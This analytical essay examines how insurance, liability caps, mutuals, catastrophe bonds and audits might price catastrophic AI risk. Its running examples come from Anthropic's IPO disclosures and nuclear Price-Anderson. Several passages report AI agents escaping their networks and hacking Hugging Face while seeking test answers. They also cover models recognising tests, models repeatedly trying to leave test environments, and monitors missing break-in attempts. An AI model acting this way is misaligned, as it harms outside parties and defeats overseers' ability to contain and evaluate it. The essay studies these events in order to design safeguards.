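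In the draft, Anthropic told investors that safety work uses a lot of resources, has unclear returns, and competes with computing power and staff for limited funds, but it gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Investors can therefore see that the company acknowledges the danger, but not how much it is prepared to spend to reduce it.

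Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes that Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's losses without limit. A developer that gives one is acting as an insurer, but without the capital rules that apply to insurers.

### How Anthropic paid the authors

Anthropic's settlement with authors shows how a developer pays a large bill. The authors sued over books that Anthropic allegedly used to train its models, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*, Anthropic paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026. A court approved the settlement in July 2026. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to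 authors* (2026), a news item from a company that sells writing software, reports that the IPO made the last $450 million due within 30 days.

Sellers reports that insurance didn't cover the whole settlement, so Anthropic had to pay at least part of it. Anthropic could easily afford this, since it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The whole settlement was about 1.1% of that amount.

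In this case a developer bore a loss above $100 million, which confirms that courts can make developers pay. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a company chooses its training data and can ask its lawyers beforehand what that choice might cost. Paying after a lawsuit also doesn't show that anyone charged the expected cost to the project when it began.

### The generative AI exclusions

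Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. Insurers can add them to commercial general liability policies, which ordinary businesses buy in case they injure someone or damage someone's property. The National Law Review describes three forms:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
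- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers a firm's products and completed work.

Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states by mid-2026, or about 48 per state, according to Bloomberg Law. One insurance group can file the same clause in many states. Filing only prepares an insurer to use the clause, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, a large insurer that can now use Verisk's exclusions, says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically.

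The effect of an exclusion depends on its exact wording. Suppose a warehouse's AI system writes a faulty safety instruction, and a forklift driver who follows it breaks a visitor's leg. If the policy excludes claims "for" AI-generated output, the warehouse can argue that the visitor's claim is for a broken leg, not for the AI's output. If it excludes claims "arising out of" AI-generated output, the insurer has a much better argument for refusing to pay.

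Insurers have an understandable reason for these clauses, because they can't charge for risks they don't know they cover. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that many insurers don't realize they could be exposed to lawsuits over injuries, such as those alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to kill themselves. The National Law Review argues that without exclusions, an insurer must either accept this unpriced risk or turn away every business that uses AI.

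An exclusion can be a step towards pricing a risk. Insurers once covered hacking under policies that didn't mention it, then excluded it, and eventually sold cyber policies with their own premiums.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes AI exclusions. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that increased uncertainty and disputes. He accepted that AI agents create some new risks, but Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes an AI exclusion. Marsh acts for the buyers of insurance, so its opposition is to be expected. If its clients move, business will go to insurers that leave AI in their general policies, whether or not those insurers charge for the risk.

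In a 2026 report that the *Journal* quotes, the think tank RAND saw a mismatch between companies' rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market, particularly in the United States. It also found that AI losses don't fit neatly into existing types of policy, which can lead to disputes over what each policy covers.

All this mainly concerns companies that use AI. But a hospital that loses its cover for AI accidents has more reason to demand an indemnity from the developer. The indemnity would move the risk to the company best able to make the system safer.

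### Who pays when an agent breaks in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI said its agents had hacked Hugging Face. A swarm of them had exploited previously unknown software flaws to escape their networks while looking for the answers to a test. This accident resembles the one in Trout's table in which a model harms strangers during testing, though it probably cost far less. Since July, other leading developers have disclosed cases in which their agents exceeded the limits set for them.

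Insurance claims are usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether these incidents led to any or who paid for the repairs. A developer's insurers could pay nothing for such a loss. Suppose an attack costs the victim $5 million, and the victim's cyber policy has a $1 million deductible. The victim's insurer pays $4 million and tries to recover it from the developer, while the victim asks the developer for the other $1 million. If the developer's liability policy has a $10 million deductible, the developer pays the whole $5 million itself.

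In that case the developer bears the full loss, as the argument for self-insurance assumes. If the victim and its insurer decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble, the developer bears none of it. Either way, the developer's insurers have no claim to learn from and may hear about the accident only through the press.

A larger claim could lead to a dispute, because cyber policies mainly protect a client against attacks on its own systems, and here the client's software would be the attacker. Verisk is already considering an optional exclusion for AI agents. Such an exclusion would be a faster response than that of terrorism insurers, who barely reacted to the smaller attacks before 2001, but it would still leave the risk unpriced.

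### A threat to directors' cover

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurance could put personal pressure on executives. Under a voluntary agreement on controls, AI companies would report safety problems internally. Sacks wrote on social media that an insurer could in some circumstances use such a report to deny cover under directors' and officers' insurance, which companies buy to protect their leaders from personal liability.

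An executive might release a model even though an engineer has reported that it keeps trying to leave its test environment. If shareholders sue after an accident and the insurer refuses to pay, the executive's own savings are at risk. That risk would matter to an executive who plans to leave in four years, and even to one whose company can easily afford the damages.

But executives could also protect themselves by making sure nobody writes the report. Cyber insurers' lawyers already discourage investigators from recording what they find, for a similar reason. The insurer's threat to refuse payment would work better if engineers had to report problems to someone outside the company, or if it also applied when executives failed to look for problems.

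Sellers notes that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this kind of insurance. Public companies usually pay more for it because they have more shareholders who might sue, so the increase doesn't show that insurers were charging for AI risk.

### Caution without an insurer

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Dario Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only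 a few months apart.

So a largely self-insured developer made a real sacrifice for safety, and Amodei didn't attribute the decision to an insurer. This counts against the view that only an insurance premium can make a developer wait. But it is one decision by one company, and fear of paying damages may have had little to do with it. Amodei was also campaigning for the whole industry to slow down. Thezvi had taken the prospectus to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if its competitors did too.

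In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei asked for laws requiring risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or release of a model they considered too dangerous. Underwriters would learn a great deal from the evaluators if the law let evaluators share their findings. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, suggests that Anthropic's position on liability may matter most to insurers. That seems plausible, because tests can improve estimates of how likely an accident is but can't predict how much a court would make the developer pay.

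### Why insurers hold back

Insurers may set low limits and exclusions because they take AI catastrophes seriously, but they would also hold back if they couldn't estimate the risk, couldn't predict what courts would do, or couldn't afford a correlated loss. In each case, something different would persuade them to offer more cover.

| Why insurers hold back | What would persuade them to offer more |
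|---|---|
| **They think a catastrophe is likely** | A much higher price, or proof that a particular developer is safer |
| **They can't estimate the risk** | Better tests and accident records, even if these showed that the risk was fairly high |
| **They can't predict what courts will award** | A leading court decision or a new law, even one that made developers strictly liable |
| **They can't afford a correlated loss** | More capital or reinsurance, even if the evidence and the law stayed the same |

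Insurers are competing hard to cover AI data centres, which Aon calls "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity." So they aren't avoiding the AI industry in general. A data centre has a known value, it can burn down like any other building, and its owner can claim without first establishing who is liable for an AI system's actions. Insurers' willingness to cover data centres fits every explanation in the table except perhaps the first, since fear of AI catastrophes needn't stop an insurer from covering a building against fire.

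The exclusions are also weak evidence that insurers fear a catastrophe. Verisk's forms treat a shop that writes advertisements with a chatbot much like a company that lets AI agents run its network. An insurer worried mainly about disasters would have more reason to distinguish between them.

There is better evidence that insurers can't measure the risk. Anthropic told investors that its models may detect when it is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety." If the developer can't fully trust its own tests, an underwriter has even less reason to trust them.

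The law is uncertain too. A 1996 law called Section 230 broadly protects American websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks it may protect AI companies less because they materially contribute to the content. Insurers can't know how much protection AI companies have until courts decide more cases, including the lawsuits over suicides.

Comparing insurance for a company's own losses from a faulty AI system with insurance for its liability to others could separate the legal explanation from the rest. Only liability cover requires the insurer to predict what a court would award. High limits for a company's own losses alongside low limits for liability would suggest that the law was the main obstacle. Munich Re's $50 million limit for model errors hints that the law isn't the only obstacle, but one insurer's limit isn't conclusive.

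Price quotes would be more informative. Suppose a broker asked ten insurers to quote for the same $100 million policy, once for a developer with strict controls and once for a careless one. If the quotes for each developer varied widely, the insurers probably couldn't measure the risk. If the quotes for each were close together, and high for both but much higher for the careless developer, the insurers would seem to believe the danger was real and to be pricing it. The broker could then ask for $1 billion of cover. If the price per dollar of cover rose steeply, the insurers were probably short of capital for such a large loss. If the developer turned down a reasonable offer, the developer was reluctant too.

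## Arrangements that change who bears the largest losses

In the 1950s, American insurers wouldn't cover nuclear reactors, and power companies hesitated to build plants because a single accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The law now divides the cost of an accident among insurers, the owners of every large reactor in the country and, if Congress agrees, taxpayers. Many current proposals for AI borrow from it.

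### How nuclear power divides the loss

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures for US nuclear liability. Each plant site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident does more than $500 million of harm to the public, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay the excess in equal shares per reactor, up to about $158 million each, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if the money runs short. The two layers total about $16.3 billion, which is the legal cap on the industry's liability. Congress would decide whether victims got any more, and the Act designates no source for that money.

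If a reactor accident did $20 billion of harm, insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners about $15.8 billion, leaving $3.7 billion for Congress to consider. The owner of the reactor that caused the accident would owe $166 million for that reactor, less than 1% of the harm and the same amount owed for every other reactor.

Under a separate rule, each American nuclear plant site must also carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for making the reactor safe and cleaning up, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Only the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells this cover.

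| Part of the loss | Who loses money | Who sets the price | Does the price respond to care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First $500 million of harm to the public** | Insurers, and the operators' mutual for a share | American Nuclear Insurers | Somewhat |
| **Next $15.8 billion** | The owners of all 95 reactors, equally | The law | No |
| **Harm above $16.3 billion** | The victims, unless Congress pays | Nobody | No |
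| **Cleaning up the plant** | The operators' mutual | The mutual | Yes, through inspection grades |

American Nuclear Insurers is a pool of insurance companies that share each policy. In *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Hanson (2021), then chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, approved a draft report to Congress that describes how the pool sets its prices. The pool has had so few claims in six decades that its underwriters rely mainly on judgment. A reactor's size and location affect the premium most, because they determine how much harm an accident could do. The underwriters also compare each reactor's operating record with those of all the others and lower or raise its premium accordingly.

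The pool sets aside about 75% of each premium and returns part of it ten years later, with the amount depending on claims across the whole industry. In 2018 it returned about 92% of what it had set aside in 2008. A careful operator gets a large refund only if the other operators have been careful too. For the second layer of coverage, the pool charged the same $30,000 for every reactor in 2019.

Even the first layer isn't purely outside insurance. In 2019 the pool passed 27% of its liability risk to the operators' mutual.

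The pool's history gives little reason to expect AI insurers to offer much larger policies once they have some experience. Its first policies, in the 1950s, paid up to $60 million, or more than $500 million in 2019 dollars. By 2019 the limit was $450 million. So after sixty years with very few large claims, insurers were still not willing to risk more on a single site, adjusted for inflation. One company left the pool after the Fukushima accident, even though the pool owed nothing for it.

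No accident has required payments from the second layer. The largest payout so far, about $71 million for Three Mile Island, was far below the first layer's limit. Nobody knows how readily the owners of 95 reactors would pay after a disaster that might also close their own plants.

### Why operators watch one another

The second layer gives each owner a small financial interest in the safety of every other reactor. Suppose better training at one plant cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident there by one in 10,000. The owner of each reactor in the country would save about $17,000 a year in expected payments, less than the cost of one inspector. The law also limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year. This protects owners from ruin, but victims might have to wait because collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

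Owners would lose far more if an accident elsewhere led the government to shut their nuclear plants, as Japan's government did after Fukushima. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) attributes the American operators' success in policing themselves to peer pressure, a fragile public trust that they all depended on, and the constant threat of government action.

The operators also gave real power to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and only its members can buy the mutual's insurance. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sending them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

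Trout thinks AI developers could copy this. In one respect they would have a stronger reason to watch one another, because there are so few of them. If five developers shared a $15 billion layer equally, each would owe up to $3 billion. If one of them then cut its yearly chance of a loss that used up the whole layer by one percentage point, each of the others would save $30 million a year on average.

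But the developer that took the measure would also save only $30 million, compared with $150 million if it carried the whole layer alone. Sharing the loss removes four-fifths of its incentive to take the measure, and the other four developers have to monitor it to restore that incentive.

It is less clear that AI developers could inspect one another well. Nuclear operators can usually share how they run their reactors without losing customers. An AI developer that opened its laboratory to a rival's engineers might reveal how it trains its models, and the rival might demand extra tests solely to delay a release. Inspectors would also have much less to compare, with five developers instead of 95 reactors.

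A small pool is also more vulnerable to a member's default. If the owner of one reactor couldn't pay, the nuclear industry's second layer would shrink by about 1%, and American Nuclear Insurers would advance up to $30 million to cover defaults from a single accident. A layer funded by five AI developers would lose $3 billion if one couldn't pay, and the developer that caused the accident would be the most likely to default.

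### What a liability cap does to a rich developer

A cap makes it easier for insurers to take part, because they know the most that courts can award. The nuclear scheme also channels liability to the operator, so that the operator's policy covers anyone else who helped cause the accident. Without this rule, every supplier would want its own policy, and insurers would have to divide their limited capacity among those policies. For AI, the equivalent would be to make the developer responsible for harm that chip makers, cloud companies and perhaps customers helped cause.

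The nuclear cap would be too low for a large AI developer. Our developer has $50 billion and faces the $500 billion accident. If it insured itself and the law capped its liability at $16.3 billion, the safety measure would reduce its expected losses by $163 million a year instead of $500 million. Critics of Price-Anderson have long complained, similarly, that it spares the nuclear industry the full cost of a major accident. The Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The American cap for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

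Trout wants a cap for AI too, but well above what developers could pay. He mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which more liability would probably reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. That cap wouldn't affect our developer's incentives, since the developer runs out of money at $50 billion, but it would matter to an insurer or a pool that had promised to pay the rest.

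### Trout's two mandates

Price-Anderson doesn't require outside insurance even for the first layer. The statute's text on OpenJurist lists self-insurance among the forms of protection the NRC may accept. In his 2025 article, Trout argues that an AI law should be stricter and compares two ways of making insurance compulsory.

Under the broad mandate, many developers and the companies that use their models would have to insure against a wide range of harms, up to about $100 million each. Insurers could write exclusions, and any insurer would qualify, including a captive. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business, spend little on studying the risk, and wait for claims to come in. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the biggest developers would use their captives.

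He thinks forbidding the exclusions would help only a little, because catastrophes would then be one item in a small policy that mostly covered other things. Someone in the industry told him that an insurer might at best set up a working group, and at worst would give the job to an employee who was already too busy.

The narrow mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more that covered failures of critical infrastructure, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and widespread failures of AI agents. The insurer would need a strong financial rating and couldn't be the developer's own captive. Trout would also have the insurer search systematically for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

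Trout expects this mandate to produce a single specialist insurer, because no ordinary insurer would want the business. If the developers formed a mutual, they would bear each other's losses and could lend it their engineers. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a pool called a joint underwriting association. The insurance companies would then bear the losses and set the price. Trout expects higher premiums and somewhat less spending on safety from such a pool, so he presents the mutual as the reward for agreeing and the pool as the penalty for failing to. He models the pool on American Nuclear Insurers, although the draft report to Congress calls membership of that pool voluntary.

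A $2 billion policy would cover a tenth of the losses from the $20 billion accident. The safety measure would cut the insurer's expected claims by $20 million a year, so even a perfectly informed insurer would take only about $20 million off the premium. The developer would save another $180 million a year on the losses it kept. Insurers quoted Trout premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit for much smaller policies. At those rates, the whole premium would be $120 million to $200 million. A finance department would notice a premium of that size, but the $20 million discount is too small to outweigh $300 million in profit lost to a rival.

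Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from the insurer's conditions, which a developer that must have the policy can't ignore.

### If nobody will sell the cover

If insurers won't cover much more than $500 million, a law requiring $2 billion of coverage might stop AI development, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory. Letting developers use captives would avoid the problem for Google and Microsoft, but smaller developers would still have no insurer, so the law would protect the largest companies from competition.

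His answer is the mutual, with the forced pool as a threat. This seems sufficient for the leading developers if the requirement is $2 billion. Five of them could supply it with $400 million each, about 0.3% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic reported in its prospectus. The answer gets weaker as the requirement rises, because a mutual with a $20 billion limit might need $4 billion from each member.

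A mutual's owners might still quote a new company a high price, either because its systems are dangerous or because they don't want to compete with it. Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less cover, in proportion to their activity. Regulators would probably also have to supervise which developers the mutual admitted and what it charged them.

### A mutual that protects its members

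The five developers would own the mutual, so they could agree to charge themselves too little, just as a captive insurer can undercharge its parent. If each paid $5 million a year for cover with expected claims of $20 million a year, together they would save $75 million a year in premiums but owe an average of $75 million a year to cover the mutual's shortfalls.

But each member would want to pay less than its rivals. If the mutual undercharged a careless member relative to the others, the other four would be paying for its accidents, and they know enough about AI to object. A mutual could therefore get the differences between premiums roughly right, and so give members roughly the right reward for being careful, even if all the premiums were too low. Low premiums would still make it too cheap to run dangerous systems on a large scale.

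The members would share an interest in weak liability laws, low industry standards and silence about near misses. Trout accepts that under negligence law, a monopoly insurer might even oppose a client that tried to raise the industry's safety standard, which is one reason he prefers strict liability.

He is less worried about lobbying. Lawyers for injured people lobby too, courts in many places award more when they know a defendant is insured, and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. This is only partly reassuring, because those were ordinary insurance companies, while the owners of an AI mutual would include some of the richest firms in the world.

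Governments might also leave safety to the mutual and never develop their own expertise. Trout replies that private and public regulation can support each other, and that the threat of government action keeps private regulators effective. The nuclear operators faced that threat from the NRC, which could close a plant, and an AI mutual would need to face a similar one.

### Cover that grows with a model's abilities

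Trout's mandate depends on whether a company is at the frontier. In a Harvard talk summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Weil instead proposed combining strict liability with insurance requirements that rise as models gain potentially dangerous capabilities. He would rely on punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure.

Suppose a developer needs $1 billion of cover for a model that writes ordinary software, and $5 billion for one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in other people's computers. If annual premiums are 6% to 10% of the cover, the second model costs $240 million to $400 million more a year to insure. The developer can pay the extra premium, remove the ability or keep the model off the market, a choice it doesn't have under Trout's flat requirement.

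Outside insurers would set the premium and would lose money in a catastrophe, up to the required amount of cover. But that amount depends on how dangerous a model could be, not on how carefully the developer handles it. Two developers with equally capable models would need the same cover, and the more careful one would pay a lower premium only if its insurer could tell that it was more careful.

The scheme also depends on measuring capabilities honestly. A developer could save hundreds of millions of dollars if its model did badly on a test, and Anthropic has warned that its models may recognize when it is testing them. Weil suggests a new assessment at every major training run or release, which would make dishonest measurement harder to hide, provided someone other than the developer did the testing.

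Insurers are least willing to cover the most dangerous models, so the highest requirement could work as a ban on them. Such a ban is easier to defend here than under Trout's mandate, because the developer could still sell its less dangerous models. People who worry about catastrophes might also say that nobody should release a model that no insurer will cover at any price.

### Bonds that pay when an AI causes a disaster

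Investors, rather than insurers, could supply the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would pay into a separate company, which would keep the money in safe assets and pay it out after a specified disaster. Until then, the developer would pay them yearly interest (the coupon). Because the money would already be set aside, victims wouldn't depend on anyone's solvency for this part of the loss.

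The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year to disasters and would want an additional four to six times that amount because the estimate is so uncertain. The coupon would then be 10% to 14%. Five developers paying $10 million a year each could support bonds of roughly $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if regulators required the bonds. For now, $500 million would pay for 2.5% of the $20 billion accident.

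Investors would set the price, with help from a proposed Catastrophic Risk Index. Independent assessors would score each developer's safety practices, and a bad score would raise its coupon. If a developer had $100 million of bonds and a perfect score would cut its coupon from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year. That might pay for better record-keeping, but not for longer tests that cost $50 million a year. With $1 billion of bonds, the saving would be $40 million a year.

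The bond also has to define a disaster:

- It could wait for a court to award damages, which would be accurate but slow.
- It could pay when something measurable happens, such as an AI acquiring more than a certain amount of resources without permission. Payment would be quick, but the measurement might not match the harm.
- It could pay when losses from AI pass a threshold across the whole industry. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, though each developer would then have less reason to be careful.

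The article suggests combining them, for example by setting the money aside when a technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

An index that affects costs will tempt developers to improve their scores instead of their safety. The article compares its index to credit ratings, which Weil uses as his main example of how paid assessors fail. Cyber insurers' questionnaires had a similar weakness.

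The reply is that investors don't have to trust the index. Developers would have to publish information about their risks and allow outside audits, and investors with their own money at stake could check the score against that evidence. This would help when a developer sold new bonds. It would help less after the sale if the contract tied the coupon to the index, because investors would be stuck with a flattering score until the bonds matured.

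Hurricane bonds appeal to investors mainly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. AI bonds would also lack this advantage, since an AI disaster would probably send technology shares down on the same day. Investors could hedge by betting against those shares, but they would want a higher return for doing so. According to the article, if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors already owned too many technology shares or didn't trust the bonds' definition of a disaster.

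### A government behind the industry

None of these arrangements would come close to paying for the $500 billion accident. In September 2026 CSIS proposed that Congress prepare a federal backstop, which would use public money for AI losses too large for anyone else to cover. Roughly the first $500 million would be covered privately, an industry pool would cover losses above that up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses beyond the pool's limit. CSIS took these figures from a July 2026 report by AIUC and others. The report's 37 co-authors included people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

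CSIS presents this as the nuclear model, but Price-Anderson promises victims less. Above the cap, Congress has committed only to consider further help.

Suppose five AI developers share a $20 billion pool equally, and the government pays for everything above it. In the $500 billion accident, our developer would pay the first $500 million and $4 billion as its share of the pool. If the law also copied the nuclear cap, it would owe nothing more and keep the other $45.5 billion that courts could otherwise take. The safety measure would then be worth $45 million a year to the developer instead of $500 million.

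A government backstop can bring back the subsidy that compulsory insurance was supposed to remove. The AIUC report itself warns that the American terrorism backstop is a subsidy in practice. CSIS replies that its version would use private money first, so developers and insurers would still lose a great deal in a disaster. CSIS would also delay the backstop until there was enough accident data to design it properly. It adds that if private insurers could handle AI risk, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing.

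The layers still give the developer a reason to avoid losses of up to about $20 billion, but no reason to care how far an accident's losses exceed that. The backstop also costs something even if it is never used. In the example, it lowers the developer's expected losses from $1 billion a year to $90 million, and the developer receives this benefit every year, whether or not an accident happens.

Congress could fix much of this by having the government pay victims and then collect what it could from the developer, whose $50 billion would still be at stake. The government could also charge developers for the backstop according to their risk, much like the proposed fee on training runs. Trout thinks a backstop could work like a tax on uninsurable risks if it were designed well, but would create severe moral hazard if it were designed badly.

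The law would also need to define exactly which events count. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion. CSIS wants Congress to specify in advance what kind of AI failure and how large a loss would qualify, and which official would certify the event.

### What audits could tell whoever sets the price

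Any mutual, insurer, investor or government that prices the risk has to know which developers are careful. From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers to have outside audits. An audit could be most useful for checking existing safeguards, such as monitoring.

In the earlier three-step model of the $20 billion accident, the developer's monitoring missed 25% of a system's attempts to break into outside computers. Suppose auditors found that the monitoring missed only 10%. The yearly chance of the accident would fall from 1% to 0.4%, and the expected yearly claims on a $2 billion policy would fall from $20 million to $8 million. An insurer that trusted the audit could take $12 million off the premium.

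The same audit would reveal much less about the other two steps. It can't show whether next year's system will attempt a break-in, and auditors of an AI company aren't experts on how much damage an attack would do.

An insurer might not trust the audit. According to CSIS, Illinois doesn't license the auditors, set standards for their independence or attach legal consequences to their findings, so developers may choose agreeable ones and file the paperwork. An insurer could address this by choosing the auditor itself, or by refusing to pay a claim if the developer had misled the auditor.

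CSIS prefers a system in which governments license independent verification organizations. Connecticut will license up to five of them in a voluntary pilot starting in July 2027. A draft federal bill would make large frontier developers hire one and have it check their safety controls every six months. The CSIS paper received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea.

Weil's objection to paid certifiers applies here because the developer still picks and pays the organization. CSIS answers that the rating agencies had no supervisor, whereas these organizations would need a public licence, and the state bills would stop their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. An insurer that relied on their work would also have its own money at risk. These are improvements, but an organization that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if its staff own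 no shares.

Some of the proposals would also make the information less useful for pricing. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a verified developer wasn't liable for the harms the verification covered, unless there was clear evidence of deliberate misconduct or concealment. Suppose victims then won only three cases in ten. An insurer's expected claims would fall by 70%, and the premium would fall too, although the system was as dangerous as before.

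Reports of accidents and near misses could provide some of the information that audits miss. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS also wants a national database of anonymous, voluntary reports, like the one that lets American pilots describe their mistakes with some protection from punishment. Anonymous reports could show underwriters how often AI systems across the industry try to escape their limits. To charge a careless developer more than a careful one, underwriters would also need reports that name the developers.
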